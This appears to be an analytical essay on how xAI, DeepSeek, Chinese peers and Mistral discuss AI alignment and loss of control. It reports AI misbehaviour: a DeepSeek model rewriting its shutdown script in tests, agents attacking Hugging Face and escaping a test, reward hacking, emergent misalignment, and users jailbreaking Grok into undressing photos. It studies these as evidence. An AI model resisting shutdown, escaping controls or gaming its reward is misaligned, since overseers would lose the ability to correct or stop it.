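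By 2026 the company was telling investors almost nothing about truth-seeking as a way to make AI safe. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell its shares, presents truth-seeking as a strength of the product. SpaceX defines it as the "relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality" and claims that access to posts on X, Musk's social network, makes its chatbot Grok better at it. The warning about Grok's output covers errors, bias, illegal content and misuse, but not loss of control. Lawyers write such warnings with lawsuits in mind, so the omission is weak evidence of what Musk believes. Still, SpaceX discusses existential threats elsewhere in the document, as a reason to settle other planets.

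### The argument from interest

Musk's case at the launch went roughly like this:

1. Somebody is going to build a superintelligence.
2. The safest thing for it to want is to understand the universe.
3. Humanity is among the most interesting things in the universe. Musk thought that the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system were probably less interesting even if one added them all together.
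4. So a superintelligence that wants to understand the universe will keep humanity.

Musk preferred making an AI truth-seeking to teaching it morality, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to teach. He also worried about what researchers call the Waluigi effect, named after a Nintendo character who is the opposite of the heroic Luigi. The idea is that an AI trained to be good has to learn what good means, and a small push could then turn it into the opposite.

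Scott Alexander replied three days after the launch, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He sympathizes with the first worry, because an AI with exactly the values of San Francisco professionals in 2023 might permanently end moral progress, even for people who like those values. He thinks there is little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI trained ChatGPT very hard against Nazism, and he had never seen it start praising Hitler as a result. He adds that if the effect were real, a maximally curious AI would also have an opposite, one that liked boring moon rocks and disliked interesting cities.

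Later research gives Musk's fear a little support. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to praise Nazis and recommend that AI enslave people. Training on one narrow task can therefore spoil a model's character well beyond that task. But the experiment didn't test Musk's specific fear, which was about training on good behavior.

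### Why interest in people isn't enough

Alexander's short answer to the main argument is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their curiosity usually harms the flies. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might keep people in tanks. Scientists have built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then went back to experiments that were worse for the rats once they knew.

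The trouble is with the comparison in step 3. Let *I*(*w*) be how interesting the AI finds a possible world *w*. Musk argues that

*I*(Earth with people) > *I*(Earth without people).

But a superintelligence could choose among all the worlds it is able to create. For people to be safe, it would have to prefer a world in which they live freely and well to every other use of the same planet, including a laboratory full of people, a billion simulations of people that take few resources to run, or (Alexander's example) a planet of sentient lizard-people. Musk only gives a reason to think that it would prefer humans to bare rock.

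A curious AI would also lose interest in human happiness as it learned more about the subject, because it would seek out whatever it didn't know yet. Alexander expects it to scan everyone, dispose of the original people and move on to something else.

A defender of Musk could answer that a patient researcher doesn't destroy what it can't replace. Human civilization keeps producing new things, and a scan taken today wouldn't include the next century's music. A superintelligence would also give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone, because the universe has so much other matter. This is probably the best reply to the fruit fly objection, since fruit flies are plentiful and there is only one human civilization. Extinction is therefore less likely than Alexander suggests. But the argument only gives the AI a reason to keep a sample of humanity, for which a nature reserve would be enough,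 and nothing in the AI's goal makes it care whether the people inside want to be there.

### How to make an AI curious

Even if curiosity did make AI safe, xAI would still have to train an AI to be curious. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* imagines a company that rewards an AI whenever it does something curious. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. But it may have learned to maximize its knowledge of every atom in the solar system. If so, once it is powerful enough, it might empty the solar system so that it can be certain it knows everything there. This is goal misgeneralization, the same problem that other developers face when they try to train obedience or kindness.

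Researchers have seen a small version of this problem. A standard way to make a program curious is to reward it for finding things it can't predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), put such a program in a maze with a television that it could switch to random channels. The channels never became predictable, so they kept producing reward, and the program took longer to learn its way through the maze. By this measure, random noise is more interesting than people. Human curiosity depends on more than unpredictability, since people care far more about what their neighbors are doing than about most facts of chemistry. Anyone who wanted an AI to share that preference would have to specify much of what people value, which is most of the alignment problem.

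Alexander grants that xAI is no worse off than other companies in this respect, but he thinks its chosen goal of maximal curiosity adds some difficulties. Obedience is useful in office work, so developers can practice on obedient AI now and correct some mistakes before the systems become dangerous. It is less clear how maximal curiosity helps with office work. Many researchers also hope to ask a slightly superhuman AI to solve alignment, but a curious one might prefer to study insects. Above all, obedience can be reversed. If Musk orders an obedient AI to be curious and it begins to dissect people, he can tell it to stop, whereas an AI made curious from the start has no reason to listen.

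This last objection holds only if a system much smarter than its owner can be made to obey. Musk has come to think it can't, and if he is right, nobody would be able to stop the AI built to obey either.

### Truth, beauty and consciousness

In a November 2025 podcast with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, Musk repeated the argument and added to it, calling truth, beauty and curiosity the three most important things for AI. He said truth matters because an AI forced to believe falsehoods will draw bad conclusions (Soap Central, *Elon Musk lists the "three most important" things for AI*) and could even "go insane" (Particle.news, *Musk Says AI Must Pursue Truth, Beauty and Curiosity to Stay Safe*). He thought curiosity about the nature of reality would lead AI to support humanity.

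Musk may intend beauty to fill the gap shown by the fruit fly example, because people often protect beautiful things they have no use for. But beauty is at least as hard to specify as curiosity, and a planet can be beautiful with no one on it.

Truth is a more promising basis for Musk's claim. Most ways of losing control of an AI involve deception at some stage, so an AI that always told people what it was planning would be much easier to correct. But an AI can seek the truth without telling it. An AI trying to get past its monitors would especially need accurate beliefs, as a spy does. Musk's argument about falsehoods concerns what the AI believes, but to be safe the AI would also have to be honest with its owners.

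In February 2026, Musk gave another version of his argument on Cheeky Pint to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He said that if people had only about 1% of all intelligence, they could hardly expect to be in charge of the rest, but they could give AI values that would spread intelligence and consciousness through the universe. He thought that the wish to understand the universe led to such values, because understanding requires someone to do the understanding. Even if it does, a universe full of conscious machines would satisfy that wish. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz concluded that Musk was "more confused than ever about alignment."

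### Grok's record

xAI has been training Grok to seek the truth since 2023, which provides a partial test of whether it can instill the trait it has chosen.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and had told it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish the prompts from then on and to monitor Grok around the clock.

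Less than two months later, Grok attacked Jews and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" (Fortune, 2025). xAI apologized and blamed old instructions that an update had restored for 16 hours. These instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. xAI said the fault was separate from the language model itself. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please.

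These explanations are plausible but not very reassuring. If a few sentences in a prompt can turn a truth-seeking model into one that praises Hitler, its truth-seeking is shallow. The episode is also ironic given Alexander's remark about ChatGPT, since the model that finally praised Hitler came from the company whose founder had warned against moralizing. By xAI's own account, the model was roughly following its instructions.

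In July 2025, users noticed that the next model, Grok 4, was looking up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that as an AI it had none, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the prompt. Nobody seems to have trained Grok to treat its owner as an authority, and it apparently worked this out for itself. Surprises like this make it risky to choose one goal for a superintelligence and trust it to develop as intended.

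Around the start of 2026, users had Grok edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to remove their clothes. Musk said that Grok refused illegal requests, and that when people got around this with hostile prompts, the company fixed the bug. Investigations and lawsuits followed. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses by the end of 2025, and complaints about such images could account for some of it, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026). A request to undress someone in a picture isn't a question about what is true, so a model needs a reason other than truth-seeking to refuse it.

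Musk's theory requires a developer to choose a trait and get exactly that trait, which xAI has not managed with Grok. Other companies' models have also behaved badly, and a chatbot that misbehaves under a bad prompt is not the same as a superintelligence with a bad goal.

### The people who work on safety

Outsiders know little about xAI's safety staff. When xAI launched, it named Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people, including the head of product safety, had left an already small safety team in the weeks before the scandal over Grok undressing people in images. A month later, a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org at xAI."

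Musk answered on X that safety was everyone's job. He called separate safety departments fake and said they exist to calm outsiders, and he pointed to Tesla's cars and SpaceX's rockets as products made safe without them. This may work for rockets, because their failures are easy to see. A misaligned AI might pass every test its engineers think of, so somebody needs time to look for problems that don't show up in ordinary work.

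In a letter described by Encode, former OpenAI employees raised xAI's record with SpaceX's investors before the share sale, listing it among the company's "unpriced risks." One of the groups behind the letter was Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that Steven Adler helped found. xAI may have changed since. Musk wrote in March that it was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after many of its staff had left, Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports. xAI also publishes a risk management framework.

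### From 20% to inevitable

Musk has given fairly steady estimates of the chance that AI will end humanity. In March 2024 he told the Abundance Summit, a conference in California, that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%. He repeated the range in Riyadh that October. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was only 20%. When he launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had more or less come to terms with the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it.

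These figures fit the coupling hypothesis quite well, since they imply that the danger is neither trivial nor hopeless, but they concern outcomes and give little information about how hard alignment is.

In August 2026 Musk spoke to the staff of Cursor, a maker of programming tools that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. Kay's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, published by The Information, is the original report of the meeting. Landymore's *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (2026) reports that Musk told the staff AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control, and that his company therefore had to build it before others did. This is a second-hand paraphrase, and his exact words might sound less strange, but it agrees with what he had said in February about people with 1% of the intelligence.

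Musk was just as alarmed in public a month later. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Musk endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day it appeared. Musk then explained that he agreed about the danger but not with the whole plan. Legum quotes him in an interview a few days later, saying of people at Anthropic and OpenAI who call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them." In the same interview, which Wallstreetcn's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* (2026) printed in Chinese, he said that any smart enough model seemed to try to escape its limits.

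If Musk meant that literally, it includes Grok. In 2023 he had argued that an AI with the right goal would be safe. But an AI that wants to understand the universe would have good reason to escape its limits, since it could learn more outside them.

The Paper's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reports that Musk also found it absurd for his rivals to put the risk of destroying humanity at 10% and then ask investors how many shares they wanted. The complaint is fair, but SpaceX had filed to sell its own shares a few months earlier, and Musk's last estimate of the risk was twice as high.

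### Why build what nobody can control

Landymore asks why it matters who builds AI first if it will escape everyone's control. He compares Musk to someone who expects nuclear annihilation and decides he had better build the biggest bomb.

The most charitable answer is that alignment still matters without control, just as the way parents raise their children still matters once they can't control them. If a superintelligence will do as it likes, the outcome depends on what it likes, which depends on who trained it. Musk would then have a good reason to want to be first if he believed xAI would give it better values than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would. Alexandr Wang at Meta also doubted that people could control a vastly superior machine, and took this as a reason to question whether anyone should build one. Musk has said since 2023 that stopping isn't realistic, and Mowshowitz notes that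 Musk also expects China to win otherwise.

The charitable version can be stated more exactly. Suppose that without xAI, the first superintelligence would have good values with probability *g*. If xAI joins the race, it wins with probability *w*, and its AI has good values with probability *h*. If a rival wins instead, the extra competition has made the rival hurry, so the rival's chance of success is a little lower than before, at *g*′. Joining the race improves the odds for humanity only if

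*wh* + (1 − *w*)*g*′ > *g*.

Suppose *g* is 80%, roughly what Musk's estimates imply, and the extra competition lowers it to 78%. If xAI has an even chance of winning, its AI needs a better than 82% chance of being good, which is only slightly better than its rivals. If xAI has one chance in ten, its AI needs a better than 98% chance. The numbers are invented, but they show that a company that is behind has a much harder case to make, because it adds to the competition whether or not it wins. Musk told the Cursor staff that Grok wasn't leading its market and desperately needed to catch up, according to Gizmodo. Nothing in Grok's record suggests that xAI is better than other developers at giving an AI the values it wants.

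Musk's position is also in some tension with his earlier statement, at xAI's launch, that he didn't want a "unipolar" future in which one company monopolized AI. If the first uncontrollable superintelligence decides what happens next, the future will be unipolar no matter which company builds it.

xAI could also do some good without winning, by pushing its rivals toward safer habits, and here Musk has made a real proposal. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports an interview from July 2026 in which he wanted the leading companies to talk every few weeks and to let one another examine new models for a week or two before release. The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem. In September he added that each company should run its own safety tests on the others' models, because companies that grade their own homework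 will miss things. Auditors could check the logs to make sure that nobody was using the tests to copy a rival's technology.

Review by rivals would be better than self-assessment because rivals have the skill to find faults and every reason to report them, though they also have a reason to exaggerate. The reviews would happen just before release, but models can do harm earlier, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test of unreleased models. The plan would also suit a company that was behind, since it would get an early look at what the leaders had built. xAI could have started by joining the Frontier Model Forum, where six of its competitors already share information about threats, but it wasn't a member in July. In September, Musk signed a voluntary White House accord that asks for internal controls and outside audits. None of this commits xAI to stop training a model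 under any particular conditions.

Musk's warnings are older than xAI, so the company's interests can't explain them. But each solution he has proposed was something he was about to build. He first described a truth-seeking AI that would spare humanity in a television interview in April 2023, a few weeks after he incorporated xAI. Earlier he had put his hopes in spreading AI widely, which was OpenAI's plan when he helped to found it, and then in connecting human brains to computers, which is the business of his company Neuralink. The coupling hypothesis would predict this pattern. We would also expect it from a man who is sincerely worried and responds to most problems by starting a company, and we can't tell from the dates which explanation is right.

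## DeepSeek and other Chinese developers: how little they say about alignment

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, seldom speaks publicly. By January 2025, when his company became famous, he had given two interviews, both to the same Chinese technology outlet, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). DeepSeek seems to have first named loss of control as a risk of its own models on December 3, 2026, more than three years after he founded it.

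Other Chinese developers work under the same government and mostly release open weights too, but they differ in how much they say about alignment. Chinese law and politics therefore can't fully explain why DeepSeek was quiet about it for so long.

### Curiosity as a reason to build AGI

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund. Fortune (2025) reports that High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would "explore the essence of AGI," and that DeepSeek began a month later as an independent research group. In a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated into English, Liang also presents the work as curiosity about AGI. On its website, DeepSeek calls itself a "research team dedicated to exploring AGI" and attributes the risks it mentions to "improper use of the model."

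Since Liang builds AGI out of curiosity, he never needed the safety rationale or its accompanying beliefs about alignment. But a leader driven by curiosity can still talk about danger. Demis Hassabis also set out to build AGI as a research project, and he signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* compares the two men and reports that Hassabis resigned from Google in August 2026 to work on drug discovery and on the effects of AGI on society.

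### Harmful content and jobs

In September 2025 Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1, the reasoning model that had made the company famous, with a long safety evaluation in the supplementary material. DeepSeek warned that people could trick R1 into explaining how to make explosives, that better reasoning can make a model's plans more workable, and that anyone who downloads the model can train away its protections. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and higher with DeepSeek's own filters running. These warnings and ratings all concern harmful content and the people who ask for it.

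The paper also describes reward hacking, an alignment problem, but DeepSeek treats it as an obstacle to training a good model rather than as a danger. DeepSeek explains that it avoided using a neural network to judge R1's work on reasoning problems because, in long training runs, a model learns to exploit such a judge. Where it could, it used fixed rules instead, such as checking a mathematical answer or running the code. It doesn't discuss what the same tendency might lead to in a much more capable system.

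Two months later, the company made its first public appearance in almost a year. Chen Deli, a senior researcher, told the government-organized World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by which he meant its effect on jobs (RTHK, *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025)). TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* quotes his prediction that AI will start to replace some work in five to ten years and could take over most human work in ten to twenty. Technology companies would then have to "take on the role of defenders."

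Chen's warning could come true even if AI were perfectly aligned. An AI that takes over most human work may be doing exactly what its owners bought it to do.

### Self-improving AI at the investor meeting

The best evidence of what Liang thinks comes from a private four-hour online meeting with investors, which OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates to May 20, 2026. Minutes of the meeting spread online in late July, and ChinaTalk reports that Liang was so furious he paused a new funding round. Neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed the Chinese transcript, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, so its details may be wrong.

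Liang told the investors that he and his colleagues had started the company out of great goodwill toward the world, to make something useful that everyone could afford. He then described how he expects AGI to arrive. Today's models can outdo people when given the full context and complete instructions, he said, but they can't replace an employee because they can't spend a couple of months learning the job, as a new hire does. DeepSeek therefore regards continual learning as the next big problem. Once somebody solves it, Liang expects models to do everything people can do, including developing their own successors, and then to work out how to build capable robots.

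Liang called the stage when AI develops its own successors a gradual singularity. In The Low Down's translation, he told an investor that "it has no critical point, but it is non-linear," because AI can speed up AI research. He said DeepSeek already wanted each model to be useful to DeepSeek first, so that the next version would come sooner.

This is recursive self-improvement, which alarmed Dario Amodei in September and Meta's Alexandr Wang in November. Liang presents it mainly as a way to save effort. He wants to solve continual learning before robotics so that the models can do the robotics and his staff don't have to work overtime.

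He never mentions safety, alignment or loss of control in the transcript, and no investor asks about them. The biggest risk he names is that his staff might leave. He regards hallucination, in which a model makes things up, as a product problem that DeepSeek will fix but not as a priority. He also discusses monopoly, which Mark Zuckerberg considers the greatest danger of AI, but he sees it as a mistake in business strategy. He argues that a company that wants 5% of the world's economic output will lose to one content with 1%, which will lose to one content with 0.1%, and so on until the profits are too small to sustain a business.

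### How much silence can show

Unlike Yann LeCun, Liang has not denied that AI could threaten humanity, as far as anyone outside DeepSeek knows. He may agree with LeCun, or share Amodei's fears and keep them to himself, or he may never have thought much about the subject.

| Date | Occasion | Risks discussed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Liang's first interview | None |
| 2024 | Liang's second interview | None |
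| September 2025 | R1 paper in Nature | Harmful content and misuse |
| November 2025 | Chen Deli in Wuzhen | Jobs |
| May 2026 | Liang's investor meeting | Staff leaving, hallucination |

DeepSeek's silence about loss of control is much weaker evidence than silence from a company whose leaders speak every week, because it covers only five occasions. To illustrate with an invented rate, suppose that someone worried about loss of control would mention it on one public occasion in four. The chance of their not mentioning it on any of five occasions would be 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Over fifty occasions, it would be less than one in a million.

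The investor meeting should count for more than the other four. Liang talked for hours about AI that builds better AI, the topic on which a worried person would be most likely to mention control. A wish not to frighten investors might explain his silence, but Amodei and Sam Altman have raised far more money while talking about catastrophe. ChinaTalk offers another explanation, that a company that is behind has an interest in believing the race is far from over. Liang's estimates of DeepSeek's lag behind the United States ranged from six months to two years, and he may have thought the danger was even further off.

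DeepSeek also didn't answer the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assessed nine developers. This is weak evidence of how DeepSeek regards alignment, because xAI didn't answer either, and its founder, Elon Musk, often talks publicly about the risk of human extinction.

### A shutdown test and a new policy

DeepSeek's behavior changed in late 2026, when it paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test the August version of its flagship model, V4 Pro, for several dangers including loss of control. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek agreed not to review, change or block the findings, which Concordia published on November 25. The model showed limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators, but it resisted shutdown in some tests.

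DeepSeek's model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down in 12% of tests with the company's filters running and in 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The 40% figure is the relevant one for people who download V4 Pro, because the download doesn't include the filters. Neither figure means that the model could have stopped a determined owner from shutting it down. But DeepSeek, an open-weight developer, had paid for evidence that its own product sometimes resists people, and had let outsiders publish it.

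On December 3 DeepSeek released a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek wrote that a growing body of research suggests frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm, as 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports. According to 赵's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (2026), DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Its examples, which Anthropic or Google DeepMind could also have given, include deception, self-replication, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals.

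DeepSeek says that before releasing any model, it will ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The question about inclination is the closest DeepSeek comes to discussing alignment. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek distinguishes models that can deceive people from models that also tend to. To apply this distinction, DeepSeek has to measure what its models tend to do, which is much harder than measuring what they can do. DeepSeek hasn't said how hard it thinks this is, or whether it expects to be able to do it for a model that develops its own successors.

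### A limit that moves with the competition

The policy sorts models into three levels, separately for each of the four risks:

- L1 models are less capable in that area than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may release their weights once they pass a safety assessment.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. They need extra analysis and safeguards, and an ethics committee has to approve the release of their weights.
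- L3 models match or beat the best closed models. They also need the committee's approval, and DeepSeek has to show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

These levels depend on other companies' models as well as on DeepSeek's. If the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80, a DeepSeek model that scores 85 is at L3. If rivals' open models reach 90 a year later, the same DeepSeek model is at L1, even though its hacking ability has not changed.

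This makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already download a better hacking model, another one doesn't help them much. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a model that resists shutdown is a new danger even if a smarter and better-behaved one is already available. The safety assessment might still catch such a model at L1, but the ethics committee wouldn't have to review it. And if every open-weight developer used the same rule, each release would make the next one easier to justify, and nobody would decide that the whole field had gone too far.

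DeepSeek also has red lines, which are supposed to stay fixed. ChinaTechNews reports that they draw on categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If DeepSeek judges a model's remaining risk unacceptable, it will not release the model. This is the closest the company comes to saying what would make it stop, but the answer is partial because it could withhold a model and keep training its successor. That matters because DeepSeek wants its models to be useful to itself first.

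The policy also departs from what Liang told investors in May. He said that DeepSeek's strongest models would probably be open, because he saw no advantage in closing them, and that the company wouldn't keep a better version for its own service. DeepSeek now approves online service and open weights separately, so it could sell access to a model it considers too dangerous to release openly. The headline of 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, announces that not every model can be open. DeepSeek says it is still committed to open weights, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists its reasons, including research, transparency and society's ability to defend itself.

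### Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, has been more open. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Z.ai's leaders have spoken more openly than DeepSeek's about existential risk, and it was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute's reviewers credited it with some safety research built into its products. But the Seoul signatories had also promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and Z.ai still hadn't published one by June 2026. DeepSeek had published that kind of document by December.

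Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, didn't answer the survey, but the reviewers found it more transparent in its technical documents than its peers were about their models' propensity for misalignment. Those disclosures came closer to addressing the question of control than anything DeepSeek had published by then.

Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. A model that is worse at hacking would also be less able to break out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did. For open weights, this is a better safeguard than a filter, because anyone can switch off a filter but would have to retrain the model to restore its hacking skills.

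Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba are also more used to speaking in public than DeepSeek. In January 2026, Z.ai's founder, Moonshot's chief executive and the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen all spoke at a summit in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* doesn't list anyone from DeepSeek among the speakers. Part of the reason DeepSeek says so little about alignment is that it says little in public about anything. Thorbecke (2025) observes in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* that the company doesn't publish long manifestos or send executives to global summits.

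### What the Chinese government says

China's government has spoken more plainly about losing control of AI than most of the country's companies have. In September 2025 a national standards committee released version 2.0 of the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which names loss of control as a threat to humanity's survival. That same month, DIGITIMES described research in which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory warned that AI systems might copy themselves onto other machines without human oversight. The laboratory singled out versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, more than a year before DeepSeek raised the question of control about its models.

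In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organized by the AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed association. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about them. DeepSeek had therefore accepted a general duty of care well before 2026. But signing a common text with 16 others reveals little about a company's own beliefs, particularly when it might be awkward to refuse.

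Part of the reason the companies say so little may be that the state already speaks about loss of control. American developers argue in public partly because they want to influence laws that don't exist yet. A Chinese developer may think that officials are handling the problem and that its job is to comply. This would explain why Liang could discuss self-improving AI for hours without mentioning control. But companies under the same government aren't equally quiet, and DeepSeek published its own definition 15 months after the state's framework appeared, which it should have had no reason to do if the state's statements were enough.

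Perhaps companies avoid the subject because it is politically sensitive. The conference in Wuzhen is evidence against this. Mass unemployment is, by Thorbecke's account, a topic that Beijing has spent years trying to bury, while loss of control appears in an official framework. A company guided by political caution would have sent its researcher to talk about control. Chen talked about unemployment instead, in front of officials. (He may of course have said more than his employer wanted, and it was only one speech.)

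A more commercial version of this idea explains more of the evidence. DIGITIMES reports that Chinese companies tend not to publicize risks because regulators and investors are slow to accept models that look risky. Under that pressure, a company could talk freely about AI in general but not about faults in its own product. This is consistent with the investor meeting, but it doesn't explain Alibaba's disclosures or DeepSeek's decision to pay for a test that showed its model resisting shutdown.

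Government rules may explain the December policy better than they explain the earlier silence. The policy's four risks are nearly the same as the four in the European Union's code of practice. Its ethics committee must have at least seven members, the minimum China set in 2023 for committees that review the ethics of sensitive research, including some work on AI. DeepSeek seems to have taken its list of risks from the European rules and its procedure from the Chinese ones. It could have done so because it had to, because it wants customers in both places, or because the rules were sensible models to copy. Companies with very different reasons for building AI now describe loss of control in similar words, and common rules are a likely cause.

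### Whether "complete passivity" is fair

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers told DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba that leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "amounts to 'complete passivity'". The criticism has force because China's framework says that people must not lose control of AI but doesn't tell developers how to find out whether a model is deceiving its testers. The developer has the model, the computing power and the researchers to work on that problem. If it doesn't, and the government discovers the danger later, a shutdown may be the only thing the government can order.

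But the phrase treats the three companies as more alike than they were. The reviewers themselves credited Z.ai with proactive research and Alibaba with unusual openness about misalignment. They also gave a failing grade for existential safety to Meta, xAI and Mistral, none of which could cite the Chinese government as a reason. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the reviewers couldn't consider DeepSeek's outside test or its policy. The criticism of DeepSeek was fair in June, when the company had no published plan, but was out of date by December.

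A developer that defers to the state and will stop when told to has already accepted a good part of what Amodei asks for. This only helps if the government is willing to give the order. It might not be, because Beijing also wants its companies to catch up with American ones. Liang told investors that he hoped to cut the gap to six or even three months.

The coupling hypothesis fits DeepSeek only moderately well. DeepSeek has never called alignment hard but solvable, and it could ignore loss of control in May and write a policy about it in December without contradicting its reason for existing. But the hypothesis is compatible with almost anything a company like this might say, so DeepSeek's silence is only weak evidence for it. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why DeepSeek changed in late 2026, since Liang's reasons for building AGI stayed the same, as far as anyone can tell.

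## Mistral and Microsoft: two commercial developers with opposite messages

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI model development at Microsoft, both used to work at DeepMind. Their companies sell AI largely to businesses and didn't enter the field to make AI safe. But Mensch says the extreme risks of AI are science fiction, while Suleyman says nobody knows how to control or align a superintelligence.

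### What Mensch denies and what he fears

In April 2024 Mensch told the New York Times that talk of AGI was "about creating God," and that as a strong atheist he didn't believe in AGI. He thought a more pressing threat was that American companies' models would shape how people in other countries understand the world.

Mistral's CEO was harsher in remarks circulating by February 2026. According to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, he said "those extreme risks are still science fiction" and dismissed most speeches about them as diversions. He said the real danger in the near future was massive influence on how people think and vote, and pointed out that the companies with this influence were the ones talking about extreme risks. He had already warned of an "information oligopoly" of assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok.

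Mensch may be right that such warnings draw attention away from the power of the companies that give them. But a true warning can do that as well as a false one, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who don't run these companies, give the same warnings. (Mensch doesn't avoid such people. The French think tank Ifri announced a dialogue between him and Hinton in *AI and Systemic Risks*.)

The danger he describes is partly an alignment problem. An assistant that quietly promotes its owner's politics is aligned with its developer but not its user. This may also happen unintentionally, as when Grok began looking up Elon Musk's opinions. A developer that wants a politically neutral assistant therefore needs some of the same techniques as one that worries about loss of control.

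In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Mistral's leadership "consistently downplays" and at times dismisses frontier risk, and that the company had not set out any strategy for control or alignment. Mensch's statements support this judgement on extinction and loss of control, which he dismissed as "science fiction", having taken much the same line two years earlier. But "frontier risk" is too broad a term for what he dismisses, because the European Union's code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of its four systemic risks, and Mensch treats something very close to it as the main danger. He was also speaking months before Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki drew their conclusions from the attack on Hugging Face, and he may have changed his mind since.

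### Open weights and European independence

Mensch's view of the danger suits his company. Mistral offers Europe a supplier of its own, and at Davos in January 2025 Mensch said it was not for sale (Berthelot and Lacqua, 2025, *French AI champion Mistral isn't for sale, CEO Mensch says*). Two months later he told Fortune (2025) that revenue had grown 25-fold in a year, though he wouldn't say from what base. Buying from Mistral is part of the solution if the main danger is that a few American companies will control what people read, but releasing the weights of very capable models is much harder to defend if the bigger worry is that people will lose control of them.

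Mark Zuckerberg also defends open weights by warning about concentrated power, but independence from America is a large part of what Mensch sells. That independence has limits, because Mistral reaches many customers through Microsoft. Mensch told the investor Elad Gil that putting Mistral Large on Microsoft's cloud brought in about 1,000 customers almost immediately (Gil, *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*).

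Open weights can also both prevent and enable manipulation. A newspaper or a government can run a model that no American company can secretly adjust, but a propagandist can retrain the model and run it where nobody monitors it.

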